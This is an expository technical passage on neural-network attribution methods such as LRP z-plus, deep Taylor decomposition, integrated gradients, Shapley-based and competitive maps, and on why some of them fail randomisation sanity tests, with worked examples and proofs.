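| z-plus rule | (1, 2) | (4, 0) |
| w²-rule | (1.4, 2.8) | (3.2, 0.8) |
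| z-B rule, pixel values from 0 to 4 | (1.5, 3) | (3, 1) |

All four maps sum to 4, and three of them have no negative scores. The network is the same in every row, so the sign of *b*'s score depends only on the root point. Bach and colleagues' deliberately bad decomposition produced the map in the last row, which looked wrong because *b* reduces the output. But the map is right when measured from (1.5, 3), because lowering *b* from 3 to 2 raises the output by 1. Integrated gradients also returns each of these maps if its baseline is the root point in that row. For a single neuron, choosing a positive rule is therefore equivalent to choosing a baseline. In a network, each neuron has its own root point, so there is generally no single baseline image for a user to inspect.

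Sixt and Landgraf found no principled way to choose the root points, and they think this undermines the theory. They prove that if the root points don't change when the input moves slightly, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and the root. With a root at zero, this is gradient times input. The result doesn't apply to the z-plus rule, because its root moves with the input (at *b* = 2.4 it would be (1.2, 2.4)). But they argue that if roots may move, a suitable choice of roots can justify any map.

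The derivation is also only approximate in deeper networks. Below the top layers, a neuron's relevance is its activation times a factor that depends on the layers above, and Montavon and colleagues treat this factor as constant. Sixt and Landgraf point out that this can hold only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, the area around it where the gradient does not change. They tested this on a random network with three layers of ten units, using 1,000 random inputs. None of the four rules they tried, including z-plus, kept all its roots in the input's region. For a related rule that approaches z-plus as one of its parameters grows, only 38.7 per cent of the roots had the same gradient as the input. One small random network is enough to refute a general guarantee, as they intended, but it doesn't show how large the errors are in trained classifiers.

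The z-plus rule can still be consistent without a sound Taylor argument, because that needs only non-negative fractions that sum to one. Montavon and colleagues checked consistency on a network trained to output 100 if a picture of two handwritten digits contained a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. Deep Taylor maps passed both conditions. A Taylor decomposition of the whole network at its nearest root gave mostly positive scores but lost much of the total. Since the formulas guarantee consistency in such a network, the result confirms that the code works and says little about whether the maps are good explanations. (Repeated over many layers, the z-plus rule also makes maps nearly independent of the later layers.)

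Ordinary classifiers break two of the assumptions. The first is that biases are never positive. For large ImageNet networks, Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as an extra neuron that gets a share of the relevance, so the pixel scores no longer sum to the output. For example, ReLU(2*a* − *b* + 1) outputs 5 at (3, 2), but *a* gets 4.29 and the bias gets the other 0.71. The second assumption is that the output is never negative. ReLU(*a*) − ReLU(*b*) outputs −4 at (1, 5). Only *a* contributes positively, so the z-plus formula assigns it the entire −4, even though *a* raised the output.

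### Four meanings of "positive"

Papers on attribution use the word "positive", or a near synonym, to mean at least four things. Montavon and colleagues use it to mean that a method's maps never contain a negative score. The z-plus rule has this property when the output is non-negative.

Conditional positivity is weaker. It forbids negative scores only when the function never decreases in any feature on the way from the baseline to the input. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* calls it non-decreasing positivity and traces it to cost sharing. If a project costs nothing when nobody demands anything, and extra demand never makes it cheaper, nobody should receive a negative bill. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), a tutorial on LRP, uses an unconditional version for positive predictions, but work on cost sharing had long used the conditional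 one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) lists it as "Conditional Nonnegativity", and *Cost sharing* includes a monotonicity axiom among the five that together only Aumann-Shapley prices satisfy. The economists Samet and Tauman found that slightly strengthening their positivity axiom leaves only marginal-cost prices instead, whose equivalent for a network is the plain gradient.

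Integrated gradients satisfies conditional positivity. If the output never falls as a feature moves towards its final value, the distance moved times the slope is never negative along the path, so the integral is not negative either. In the running example with a zero baseline, raising *b* from 0 to 2 lowers the output, so the condition does not apply and the score of −2 is allowed. With the baseline (0, 4), both features move in the direction that raises the output, and integrated gradients gives the scores (3, 1).

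The condition also matters to the theory of path methods, which add up the slopes along some route from the baseline to the input. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that additive ways of sharing costs are combinations of path methods, and Sundararajan and colleagues carried this result over to networks. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* showed that the result fails for networks. Their outputs can fall as well as rise, so methods may give negative scores, and this allows routes that double back. Take the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), and a route from (0, 0) that goes once round the unit square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), then through (1, 0) again to (1, 1). It gives $x_1$ a score of −1 and $x_2$ a score of 2. These sum to the output of 1, but $x_1$ should not have a negative score, because the product never falls as either factor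 grows. Conditional positivity excludes this case and, together with completeness and two other axioms, restores the theorem for smooth functions.

A third use of "positive" refers to processing a map after the method has finished. Taking absolute values turns (6, −2) into (6, 2), which sums to 8 and makes *b* appear to support the output. Setting negative scores to zero gives (6, 0), which sums to 6. The final ReLU in Grad-CAM's formula also sets negative scores to zero. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* assumes rescaled or clipped scores when it uses a map as a mask over the image. Clipping and the z-plus rule highlight the same pixel here, but clipping leaves *a* with a score of 6, which is more than the whole output.

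Positive propagation means dropping negative quantities at every layer during the backward pass. The z-plus rule drops negative contributions, and Guided Backpropagation drops negative signals. Guided Backpropagation can still produce negative scores, as it does on the running example, where it gives (2, −1). It can even give a negative score to a feature that raises the output. For example, the function ReLU(10 − *a*) − ReLU(10 − 2*a*) equals *a* between 0 and 5. At *a* = 1, Guided Backpropagation discards the negative signal to the second ReLU and keeps the positive signal to the first, whose input falls as *a* rises, so *a* gets a score of −1.

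| Method | No negative scores | Conditional positivity | Positive propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | No: (6, −2) | Yes | No |
| Absolute value of integrated gradients | Yes: (6, 2) | Yes | No |
| Guided Backpropagation | No: (2, −1) | No | Yes |
| z-plus rule, output not negative | Yes: (4, 0) | Yes | Yes |

### Can a feature count against a class?

The argument for positivity in the strict sense of Montavon and colleagues has three premises:

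1. The output measures how much of an object is present, and zero means none.
2. A map should divide that amount among the pixels, with nothing left over.
3. No pixel contributes a negative amount.

No score should be negative if the output measures an amount, the scores divide up the whole amount, and no pixel can contribute a negative amount. The first assumption holds for probabilities and counts but not for logits, whose zero point is arbitrary. The second assumption is completeness. Most of the disagreement is about whether a pixel can contribute a negative amount.

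An objection to positivity is that some features count against a class, as stripes are evidence that an animal is not a horse. In the running example, setting *b* to zero would raise the output from 4 to 6, but a map that gives *b* a score of zero does not show this.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* acknowledges that a map needs negative relevance when a prediction is uncertain, because some inputs may contradict the prediction. It recommends another LRP rule, alpha-2 beta-1, which divides twice a neuron's relevance among the inputs that excite it and the negative of that relevance among those that inhibit it. This gives (8, −4) on the running example. The sign of *b*'s score is now right, but its size isn't informative. At (3, 0.2), *b* reduces the output by only 0.2, to 5.8, yet the rule gives *b* a score of −5.8, because a lone inhibiting input always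 receives the full negative share.

Defenders of positivity can reply that it was meant for functions that measure how much of an object is present. This is a fair reply for a function such as a count, where each part of the image can only add to the total. But some inputs can lower a function's output even if that output is never negative, as *b* does in ReLU(2*a* − *b*). The same is true of the digit network on which Montavon and colleagues tested their method. They kept its biases at or below zero during training, but drew its starting weights from a distribution centred on zero and allowed negative ones.

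The reply works only if the function never decreases between the baseline and the input, and conditional positivity already rules out negative scores for such functions. Strict positivity adds a requirement only when some feature lowers the output relative to the baseline. A method can then satisfy it only by measuring that feature from a different reference point or by assigning its effect to other features.

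Changing the reference point is sometimes reasonable. An edge detector needs one side of the edge to be dark, so it makes sense to credit the dark pixels for being dark. With pixel values from 0 to 4, the z-B rule gives the running example scores of (3.6, 2.4) at (3, 0), so the black pixel gets some credit, whereas gradient times input would give it none. Montavon and colleagues similarly found relevance on both sides of a volcano's outline in a photograph, and they argue that the network needs both sides to detect it.

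Attributions that are never negative make evidence against a class hard to find. If a third pixel *c* has no effect on the output, the z-plus rule gives both *b* and *c* a score of zero, even though *b* lowered the output by 2 units. A doctor who wants to know why a network gave a diagnosis a low score would need to tell those two pixels apart.

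## Why complete methods can keep the look of the input

Positivity cannot explain the mixed results of gradient times input and integrated gradients, because both methods give negative scores with or without randomisation. The bird stays visible in their maps because both methods multiply a gradient by the input, and this multiplication also makes their scores add up.

### The input as a multiplier

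A linear model shows the mechanism most simply. Let

$$f(x) = w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

The gradient is $w$ for every image. SmoothGrad also returns $w$, because averaging a constant changes nothing. These scores have no reason to sum to the output. But the output is itself a sum of products, so a method can divide it up by giving each pixel its own product, $w_i x_i$. Gradient times input does this, and so does integrated gradients with a zero baseline. (Adebayo and colleagues print an extra factor of ½ in this case. Completeness exposes the slip, because the halved scores would sum to half the output.)

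If we replace $w$ with random numbers, the gradient map becomes white noise, but the integrated-gradients map becomes what Adebayo and colleagues call "a noisy version of the input image". This is because randomisation changes the weight in each product but not the pixel value. A pixel with value 0 still scores 0 whatever the weights are, and a pixel with value 0.9 usually gets a score of larger magnitude than a pixel with value 0.1.

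If the baseline is not zero, the multiplier is $x_i - x'_i$, so the map retains the difference between the image and the baseline. With a white baseline, the map of a random linear model looks like a noisy photographic negative of the image.

### Multiplying a picture by noise

Adebayo and colleagues checked this explanation with an experiment that needs no network. They multiplied an image $x$ by each of two random vectors, $u$ and $v$, with one entry per pixel. The two products look like each other and like the image. They tried truncated normal and uniform random numbers, and concluded that the structure of the input dominates the gradient, especially when most of the input is zero.

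A short calculation shows how strong the effect should be. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the pixels have the value 1 and the rest are 0, like ink on a blank page, and suppose the entries of $u$ and $v$ are independent normal numbers with mean zero. In a large image, the signed scores of the two maps have a correlation of about zero, because the signs of $u$ and $v$ are unrelated. The absolute scores have a correlation of about

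$$\frac{1-p}{\pi/2 - p}.$$

The correlation is 0.58 if a fifth of the page is ink, but only 0.15 if nine tenths of it is, because the multiplier is then nearly the same everywhere and adds little pattern. No network is involved, so the correlation depends entirely on the picture. This fits the results of Adebayo and colleagues' label randomisation test, where the input persisted most clearly on MNIST, whose digits sit on a background of zeros.

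The image can also affect the gradient itself, which in a real network is not independent noise. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position, and an output that sums the ReLU values. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights for the neighbouring positions where the ReLU is on. Inside a uniform patch, the ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and some are off, so the gradient differs and the edge appears in the map, even when the gradient is not multiplied by the input. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that stacked layers behave the same way. The plain gradient passes the tests on deep networks, so this effect is probably much weaker there than the effect of multiplying by the input.

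### Must a complete map depend on the exact input?

Within each linear region, a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, $w \cdot x + b$. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) calls a map weakly dependent on the input if it is the same throughout a region and is determined by that region's $w$ and $b$. The gradient is weakly dependent in this sense. In the running example, ReLU(2*a* − *b*), it is (2, −1) wherever 2*a* is greater than *b*.

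Completeness in the ordinary sense conflicts with weak dependence. The output is 4 at (3, 2) and 6 at (4, 2). Both points are in the same region, so a weakly dependent method gives them the same map, and one set of scores cannot sum to both 4 and 6.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove something stronger, because their definition of completeness is looser. They call a map complete if some fixed function $\phi$ can recover the output from the map and the input together:

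$$\phi(S(x), x) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } f \text{ and } x.$$

The scores don't have to sum to anything. Under this definition the plain gradient is complete for networks without biases, since $\phi$ can multiply it by the input and add up the results. Their proposition is that even this looser completeness is, in general, incompatible with weak dependence. The proof has four steps:

1. With $D$ input features, a region's function has $D + 1$ parameters, namely $D$ weights and a constant. A map has only $D$ scores.
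2. Two different functions must therefore share a map.
3. Given that map and an input $x$, $\phi$ returns a single value, so the two functions must have the same output at every $x$ in the region.
4. Two linear functions with constants that agree throughout an open region are identical, which contradicts step 2.

For example, ReLU(2*a* − *b*) and ReLU(2*a* − *b* + 1) both have the gradient (2, −1) at (3, 2), but their outputs are 4 and 5. The gradient and the input are therefore not enough to tell the two networks apart.

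The second step assumes that a method's scores vary continuously with $w$ and $b$, which the paper does not state. No continuous function can pack $D + 1$ real numbers into $D$ without losing information, but a discontinuous one can, for instance by interleaving the digits of two of the numbers. The assumption excludes only artificial cases like this.

Srinivas and Fleuret also prove a version with a baseline, and they note that the conflict disappears if the network has no biases, or if the input and the baseline lie in the same region.

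Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate a drawback of completeness with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (10, 6) at (4, 4), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The feature with the larger attribution changes from $x_1$ to $x_2$, although at all three points the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. They call this counter-intuitive, but it is to be expected from a method that accounts for the whole path from the baseline, since two thirds of the path to (1.5, 1.5) runs through the region where $x_2$ matters more.

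The result does not prove that complete methods must fail randomisation tests. Weak dependence concerns different inputs to a single network, whereas a randomisation test keeps the input fixed and changes the network. Srinivas and Fleuret list both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation as weakly dependent, but the two get opposite results on the tests.

The proposition also allows complete maps that do not look like the input. For example, we can multiply all the gradient's scores by one common factor, chosen so that they sum to the output. In the running example the factor is 4 at (3, 2), which gives (8, −4), and 6 at (4, 2), which gives (12, −6). These maps are complete and vary within the region, as they must, but they vary only in scale and keep the gradient's pattern. So a method can be complete without multiplying each pixel's score by that pixel's value. This one is not a good attribution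 method, though, because the factor is undefined when the slopes sum to zero and reverses every sign when it is negative.

Srinivas and Fleuret's solution is to score the biases as well as the features. For ReLU(2*a* − *b* + 1) at (3, 2), the gradient is (2, −1) and the bias contributes 1. Multiplying the gradient by the input and adding the bias gives 6 − 2 + 1 = 5, the output. This longer list of scores has both properties, and it changes with every parameter that affects the output, whereas the gradient stays the same whatever bias is added to the final output. To draw a single heat map, however, Srinivas and Fleuret multiply the gradient by the input and add the rescaled sizes of the bias terms, so the image's pattern can reappear in the map through the first term.

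### Removing the multiplier

Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the effect of the multiplier by computing integrated gradients with and without it. The version without it is the average gradient along the path from the baseline. They ran the cascading randomisation test on Inception with ten random draws for each layer.

The image remained visible in the maps made with the multiplier, but the maps made without it looked random from the third layer onwards. The structural similarity between the original and randomised maps was roughly twice as high with the multiplier. The signed rank correlation was near zero for both versions, so it did not show this difference.

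They also tried eight methods without the multiplier. Those that leave the backward pass unaltered all responded to randomisation, and so did DeepLIFT. In the label randomisation test on MNIST, the integrated gradients map kept the shape of the digit with the multiplier but looked random without it.

The same experiment gave a different result on text, where both versions of integrated gradients responded to randomisation. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used BERT, a language model, which they had trained further to classify the sentiment of film reviews. BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated gradients scores every number in the list, and these scores are added up to give one score per token. The median cosine similarity between the original and randomised maps was close to zero.

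Integrated gradients on text is complete and uses the multiplier, but it still changes when the weights do. Kokhlikyan and colleagues give two reasons for this. Embeddings have no visible structure like that of images, and positive and negative products cancel when they are added up to give token scores. Adding them up preserves completeness because the total stays the same. The multiplier seems to be a problem mainly when the input has a recognisable pattern and each part of the pattern keeps its own score.

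Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured infidelity in the image experiment. This error measure generalises completeness by checking whether the scores predict how the output changes when the input does. For integrated gradients with the multiplier, mean infidelity over ten images was 2.8 on the trained network. After they randomised a second block of layers, it never fell below 1,200, and it reached 12.7 million at one stage. They think that random weights make the gradients noisier and the approximation of the integral less accurate. Part of the rise may reflect scale, because infidelity is a squared error and grows if the random network has larger outputs. Even so, the maps kept the look of the input while infidelity rose sharply, which is hard to explain if completeness is what preserves that look.

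### Making the labels compete

Gupta and Arora keep the multiplier and try to remove its effect. They noticed that the gradient-times-input maps for different labels share many features of the image. For an MNIST image of a 3, the 3 is also clearly visible in the maps for "7" and "5". A pixel that scores highly for every label does little to explain why the network chose one of them.

Their method, Competitive Gradient ⊙ Input, computes a map for every label and lets the labels compete for each pixel. The chosen label wins a pixel in either of two cases:

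- its score is positive and at least as high as every other label's score;
- its score is negative and at least as low as every other label's score.

The final map keeps the chosen label's score for the pixels it wins and sets the rest to zero. Here is an example with four pixels, three labels and complete maps:

| Label | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum (logit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
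| Dog (chosen) | 7 | 4 | −3 | 2 | 10 |
| Cat | 1 | 5 | −1 | 1 | 6 |
| Fox | 2 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| Dog, after competition | 7 | 0 | −3 | 2 | 6 |

Pixel 2 scores 4 for "dog" but 5 for "cat", so the competition removes it from the "dog" map. Completeness justifies comparing the two scores. Gupta and Arora add that the 5 is a larger share of a smaller total, which makes the pixel look more like evidence for a cat. After the competition, the scores in the "dog" map sum to 6 instead of 10, so the new map is no longer complete.

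Gupta and Arora expect a random network's map to be almost blank. They reason that if $k$ labels are equally likely to give a pixel its highest score, the pixel becomes zero with probability $1 - 1/k$. They overlook that a pixel also survives if the chosen label gives it its lowest score and that score is negative. If the scores are independent and symmetric around zero, the chosen label has the highest score with probability $1/k$ and the lowest with probability $1/k$. For large $k$, the highest is almost certainly positive and the lowest almost certainly negative, so about $2/k$ of the pixels survive. With the ten labels of MNIST, that is 20 per cent instead of 10. With the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, it is 0.2 per cent, or about 100 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, so their prediction of a nearly blank map still holds there.

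Gupta and Arora need a separate argument for why competition doesn't also blank out the map of a trained network. Part of it relies on completeness. If the scores sum to the logit, a high logit means the gradient and the input point in similar directions. After scaling both to length one, they find an inner product of 0.1 to 0.2 for the chosen label, compared with about 0.01 for two random vectors of 10,000 entries. In simulations with two labels that share half their features, the chosen label kept a substantial part of its total after competition. They describe the simulated model as simplistic.

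The tests went as they predicted. On VGG-19, the competitive map was almost blank after they randomised any single layer, and in the cascade it was almost blank once the final layer was random. With LRP on VGG-16, the same rule removed much of the bird but not all. On the AlexNet they had trained on shuffled MNIST labels, it removed the outline of the 3. They present these results as pictures, without similarity scores, so it is hard to say how large the improvement is or how much it varies between images.

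Completeness makes it reasonable to treat the scores as votes, but it matters less to the method than the motivation implies, because the gradients determine which pixels survive. Every label's score for a pixel contains the same factor, $x_i$. If $x_i$ is positive, dividing by it changes neither the signs nor the order of the scores. If it is negative, dividing by it reverses both, which only exchanges the two ways of winning. For any nonzero pixel, the chosen label therefore wins exactly when it would win a competition between the plain gradients.

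### Complete maps that do change

Some complete methods respond to randomisation without any repair. Removal-based methods remove features, usually by replacing them with baseline values, and record how the output changes. The Shapley calculation is a removal-based method, and its map for the running example, (5, −1), is complete because it sums to 4. Occlusion removes one feature at a time from the full input and gives (4, −2), which sums to 2. RISE averages the output over all combinations that include a feature and gives (5, 2), which sums to 7.

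*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) tests these three methods and two others, Banzhaf values and LIME, with cascading randomisation. Banzhaf values resemble Shapley values but weight all combinations equally, and in general they are not complete. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for different combinations. One dataset describes white wines by 11 measurements, few enough to compute the scores exactly from all 2,048 combinations. The other datasets contain images, from which the researchers removed square patches instead of single pixels.

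On the wine data, once the whole network was random, the correlation between the original and randomised maps fell to almost zero for the removal-based methods but stayed around 0.5 for integrated gradients and gradient times input. On MNIST, it fell only slightly for these two gradient methods, while the removal-based maps changed much more. The two larger image collections showed similar trends, although some randomised networks gave constant maps, for which a correlation is undefined. Completeness made no difference to whether a removal-based method passed, since Shapley values are complete and occlusion and RISE are not.

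It is less clear why they pass. Lin and colleagues prove that if two models' outputs never differ by more than some amount, their Shapley maps differ by at most $2\sqrt{d}$ times that amount, where $d$ is the number of features. They say the bound suggests the test results they found. But the bound is only an upper limit, so a large change to the model could leave the map unchanged, and even a method that always returned the same map would satisfy it.

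Removing features does not always avoid the input factor either. For the linear model $w \cdot x$ with a zero baseline, removing pixel *i* always lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, so the Shapley and occlusion maps are the same as gradient times input and would keep the look of the image just as well. Scoring whole patches may help on images, because the contributions of different pixels can cancel, as they do within an embedding, but this cannot be the full explanation, since the wine measurements were scored separately. The difference must depend partly on how real networks depart from linearity, and perhaps on the choice of replacement values.

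Integrated gradients itself passes in some settings. Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026), in *GNN-VIEW*, applied it to a weather model that forecasts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its two most recent states. Each map explains one variable at one place and has about 4.8 million scores. They randomised all the weights at once, with five different random seeds, and made four comparisons:

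- the trained model's map with the random models' maps;
- the random models' maps with each other;
- the trained model's map with the input;
- the random models' maps with the input.

The trained model's map resembled the random models' maps less than the random models' maps resembled each other. This held for a forecast of Hurricane Laura, for 50 random targets and for 50 targets with especially large errors. The maps had almost no spatial correlation with the input. Variables with larger input values tended to get larger total scores, though, so the multiplier still had some effect. Lucatelli and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients performs "fairly well in this specific context".

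The task probably explains the result. An image classifier's logit can depend on the whole photograph, so the gradient is spread widely, and multiplying it by the input can reproduce the look of the photograph. A forecast for one place depends mostly on conditions nearby, so most scores are close to zero even where the input is large. Gradient times input is not complete for this model, but it was about as sensitive to randomisation as integrated gradients.

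Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026), in *GeoXplain*, report a similar result for Aurora, a larger weather model. The integrated-gradients scores missed the required total by about 1 per cent or less in most cases, and randomising the full model removed the learned structure from the maps. They describe these checks as necessary but not a complete diagnosis. The two weather studies come from the same university and share three authors, so they are not fully independent.

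### Separating the total from the multiplier

Taking the multiplier out of integrated gradients also makes it incomplete, so the image experiment of Kokhlikyan and colleagues cannot by itself show which change removed the picture. Other cases separate the two:

| Map | Complete | Multiplied by the input | After randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, images | Yes | Yes | Picture persists |
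| Integrated gradients without the multiplier, images | No | No | Picture disappears |
| Gradient times input, image networks with biases | No | Yes | Picture persists |
| Integrated gradients, text | Yes | Yes, then summed over each token | Changes |
| Shapley values, wine data | Yes | Not explicitly | Changes |

Gradient times input on VGG-19 is the most useful case, because the bird remains visible in the map even though the network's biases make the map incomplete. Completeness is therefore not necessary for the picture to persist, and the text and wine results show that it is not sufficient either. The multiplier explains the persistence on images much better, provided that the input has a visible pattern and nothing cancels it.

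Completeness guarantees that the scores sum to the difference between the network's output and its baseline output. If randomisation lowers a logit from 12 to 0.5 and the baseline output is zero in both networks, the sum of a complete map must also fall from 12 to 0.5. But the usual comparisons discard this total. Adebayo and colleagues rescale every map to run from −1 to 1 before displaying it, and they argue that properties such as completeness don't affect how people perceive the picture. Rank correlation ignores scale too. Printing the sum beside each heat map would show the change, but the sum is just the logit, which anyone can read from the network without a map.

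## How passing only positive relevance backwards loses the later layers

The z-plus rule satisfies both completeness and positivity in the networks that Montavon and colleagues had in mind, yet its maps look nearly the same when the later layers are randomised. Those layers may determine almost nothing about a map except its total. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, trace this to the backward pass multiplying many non-negative matrices together.

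### Two ways to preserve the total

For a given image, the shares of relevance that the z-plus rule assigns at one layer form a matrix. Column *j* lists the fractions of neuron *j*'s relevance that go to each neuron below, so its entries are non-negative and sum to one. Let $Z_1$ be the matrix nearest the input and $Z_n$ the one nearest the output, and let $v$ contain the logit of the chosen class and zeros for the other classes. The map is then

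$$R = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, v.$$

Choosing another class changes $v$. Randomising the top layer changes $v$ and $Z_n$, but the layers below process the image as before, so their matrices stay the same. Whether the map changes depends on how much of the difference remains after multiplication by those matrices.

Suppose every layer has two neurons and the same matrix:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

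Each step is positive and complete. Now take two opposite relevance vectors at the top, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and pass both of them down. For comparison, do the same with a matrix that preserves the sum but has negative entries:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| Steps | *A*, from (1, 0) | *A*, from (0, 1) | *B*, from (1, 0) | *B*, from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
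| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | (1.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | (2.5, −1.5) | (−1.5, 2.5) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | (4.5, −3.5) | (−3.5, 4.5) |
| 5 | (0.5725, 0.4275) | (0.5700, 0.4300) | (16.5, −15.5) | (−15.5, 16.5) |

With *A*, the difference shrinks to 0.3 of its size at each step and is 0.0024 per entry after five steps. This is because every column of *A* has at least 0.4 in the first row and at least 0.3 in the second, so 70 per cent of the relevance goes to the same neurons wherever it starts. Only the remaining 30 per cent depends on the starting point. With *B*, the difference doubles at each step and reaches 32.

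Completeness at every layer therefore does not by itself make a backward pass lose information about where relevance came from, but completeness combined with positivity at every layer favours that loss. If two different relevance vectors have the same total, multiplying both by a non-negative matrix whose columns sum to one never increases the total absolute difference between them, and reduces it when every pair of columns shares a row in which both entries are positive.

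The two vectors converge in direction mainly because *A* has no negative entries. Multiplying *A* by 4 destroys completeness, but the vectors still end up pointing in almost the same direction. A few negative entries don't guarantee that differences between the vectors survive. The matrix with rows (1.2, 0.9) and (−0.2, 0.1) preserves the sum and contains a negative entry, but it shrinks differences exactly as fast as *A* does. *B* does preserve differences, but after five steps it has turned a relevance of 1 into two large scores that nearly cancel.

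### The theorem and its conditions

A rank-1 matrix sends every vector to a multiple of one fixed direction. It has the form $c\gamma^\top$, so multiplying it by $v$ gives $c$ times the single number $\gamma^\top v$. Sixt and colleagues prove that

$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty} A_i = c\,\gamma^\top$$

for a sequence of matrices that meets these conditions:

- All entries are non-negative, no matrix has a column of zeros, and the matrices don't grow without limit in size.
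- The sequence $A_1, A_2, \dots$ approaches a limit.
- The limit has no column of zeros and no two columns that are orthogonal, which for non-negative columns means that they share no row where both are positive.

For the z-plus rule, the columns of the product also sum to one, so in the limit they are all the same vector $c$. The map is then the logit times $c$, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" would differ only by a scale factor. If randomising the last layer made the logit negative, every score would change sign, but the pattern would otherwise stay the same.

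In the proof, the columns of $A_1$ can be pictured as arrows in the positive quadrant that together span a cone. Each column of $A_1A_2$ is a sum of those arrows with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone. Multiplying by $A_3$ gives arrows inside the new, narrower cone, and so on. In the example, the angle between the two arrows shrinks from 90 degrees to about 33, 10 and then 3 degrees, and after five steps it is about a quarter of a degree. The final direction must lie inside the cone of $A_1$, the matrix nearest the input, so early layers keep their influence while later ones lose it.

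Sixt and colleagues make this rigorous by tracking the cosine of the largest angle between any two columns. The cosine never falls, because the cone never widens, and it cannot exceed 1, so it converges. If its limit were below 1, the cosine would have to grow by at least a fixed factor infinitely often, which is impossible. The argument fails only for certain limit matrices, which the conditions exclude.

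The last lines of the proof also exclude columns with a single non-zero entry, an exclusion that the theorem's wording omits. Matrices in general need this exclusion. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2) has columns that are not orthogonal, but applying it repeatedly leaves (1, 0) unchanged and turns (0, 1) towards the diagonal, so the two vectors stay about 45 degrees apart. The columns of this matrix sum to 1 and 3. If every column sums to one, any overlap between the columns draws the vectors together. So completeness does contribute something to the result after all, because it makes the exclusion unnecessary for the z-plus rule.

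The layers of a trained network don't meet the requirement that the matrices approach a limit, but other versions of the result don't need it. *Normalized image of a vector by an infinite product of nonnegative matrices* (2022) notes that the result holds if every factor comes from a finite set of matrices whose entries are all strictly positive. Each such matrix has a Birkhoff contraction coefficient (a measure of how strongly it draws directions together) below 1. Convolutional layers don't satisfy this condition either, because most of their matrix entries are zero.

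### How far a real network gets

In a network with finitely many layers, the later layers keep some influence, so it matters how quickly that influence fades. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16, which has 16 layers with weights. When the matrices were non-negative, even with half their entries set to zero, the columns of their product approached a single direction exponentially fast. After seven multiplications, the remaining differences were too small for the computer's arithmetic to represent. However, the simulation treated each 3 × 3 filter as a 1 × 1 filter, so it ignored positions in the image.

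A 1 × 1 convolution never moves relevance between positions, so the columns for different positions are orthogonal and the theorem applies only within each position. The mix of channels at a position may become fixed while the later layers still determine how much relevance that position gets. Larger filters overlap and spread relevance to neighbouring positions, so relevance can converge across the whole image, but more slowly than in dense layers. Convergence is faster on small grids, such as the 7 × 7 grid in the last block of ResNet-50, which a few 3 × 3 filters can cover.

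Residual networks such as ResNet-50 also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. In the backward pass, the copy contributes an identity matrix, whose columns are orthogonal. If half of the relevance in the example takes the skip connection at every step and the other half goes through *A*, the difference shrinks to 0.65 of its size per step instead of 0.3. After five steps it is 0.116 instead of 0.0024, so skip connections slow the shrinkage but don't stop it.

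Sixt and colleagues then ran experiments on three image classifiers, using 200 validation images. One was a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, trained on CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes). The other two, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, were trained on ImageNet. They tested the z-plus rule, deep Taylor decomposition and several other methods that alter the backward pass, and included the gradient and other methods for comparison.

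Their random-logit test compares the maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that lose the later layers, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the rest. In one VGG-16 example, they rescaled the z-plus maps for "King Charles spaniel" and "Persian cat" to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted the first from the second. The L1 norm of the result, which measures absolute differences, was 0.000371.

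Cascading randomisation split the methods into the same two groups on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In one group, the SSIM between the original and new maps stayed close to 1 even after randomisation reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the z-plus map, as the theory predicts. Sixt and colleagues therefore compared each original map with both the new map and its negative, and kept the higher similarity.

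The third measurement, cosine similarity convergence, tests the theorem more directly. It leaves the network alone and replaces the relevance at a chosen layer with two vectors of random numbers. The method passes both vectors backwards as usual, and at each lower layer the experimenter computes

$$s_{\cos}(a, b) = \frac{a^\top b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 if the two results point in the same direction. Five random vectors per image gave 1,000 paths in total. All the altered methods except DeepLIFT and LRP's z-rule, which amounts to gradient times input, reached a similarity of at least 0.99. On the CIFAR-10 network, six layers were enough to bring the median for the z-plus rule above 0.999999.

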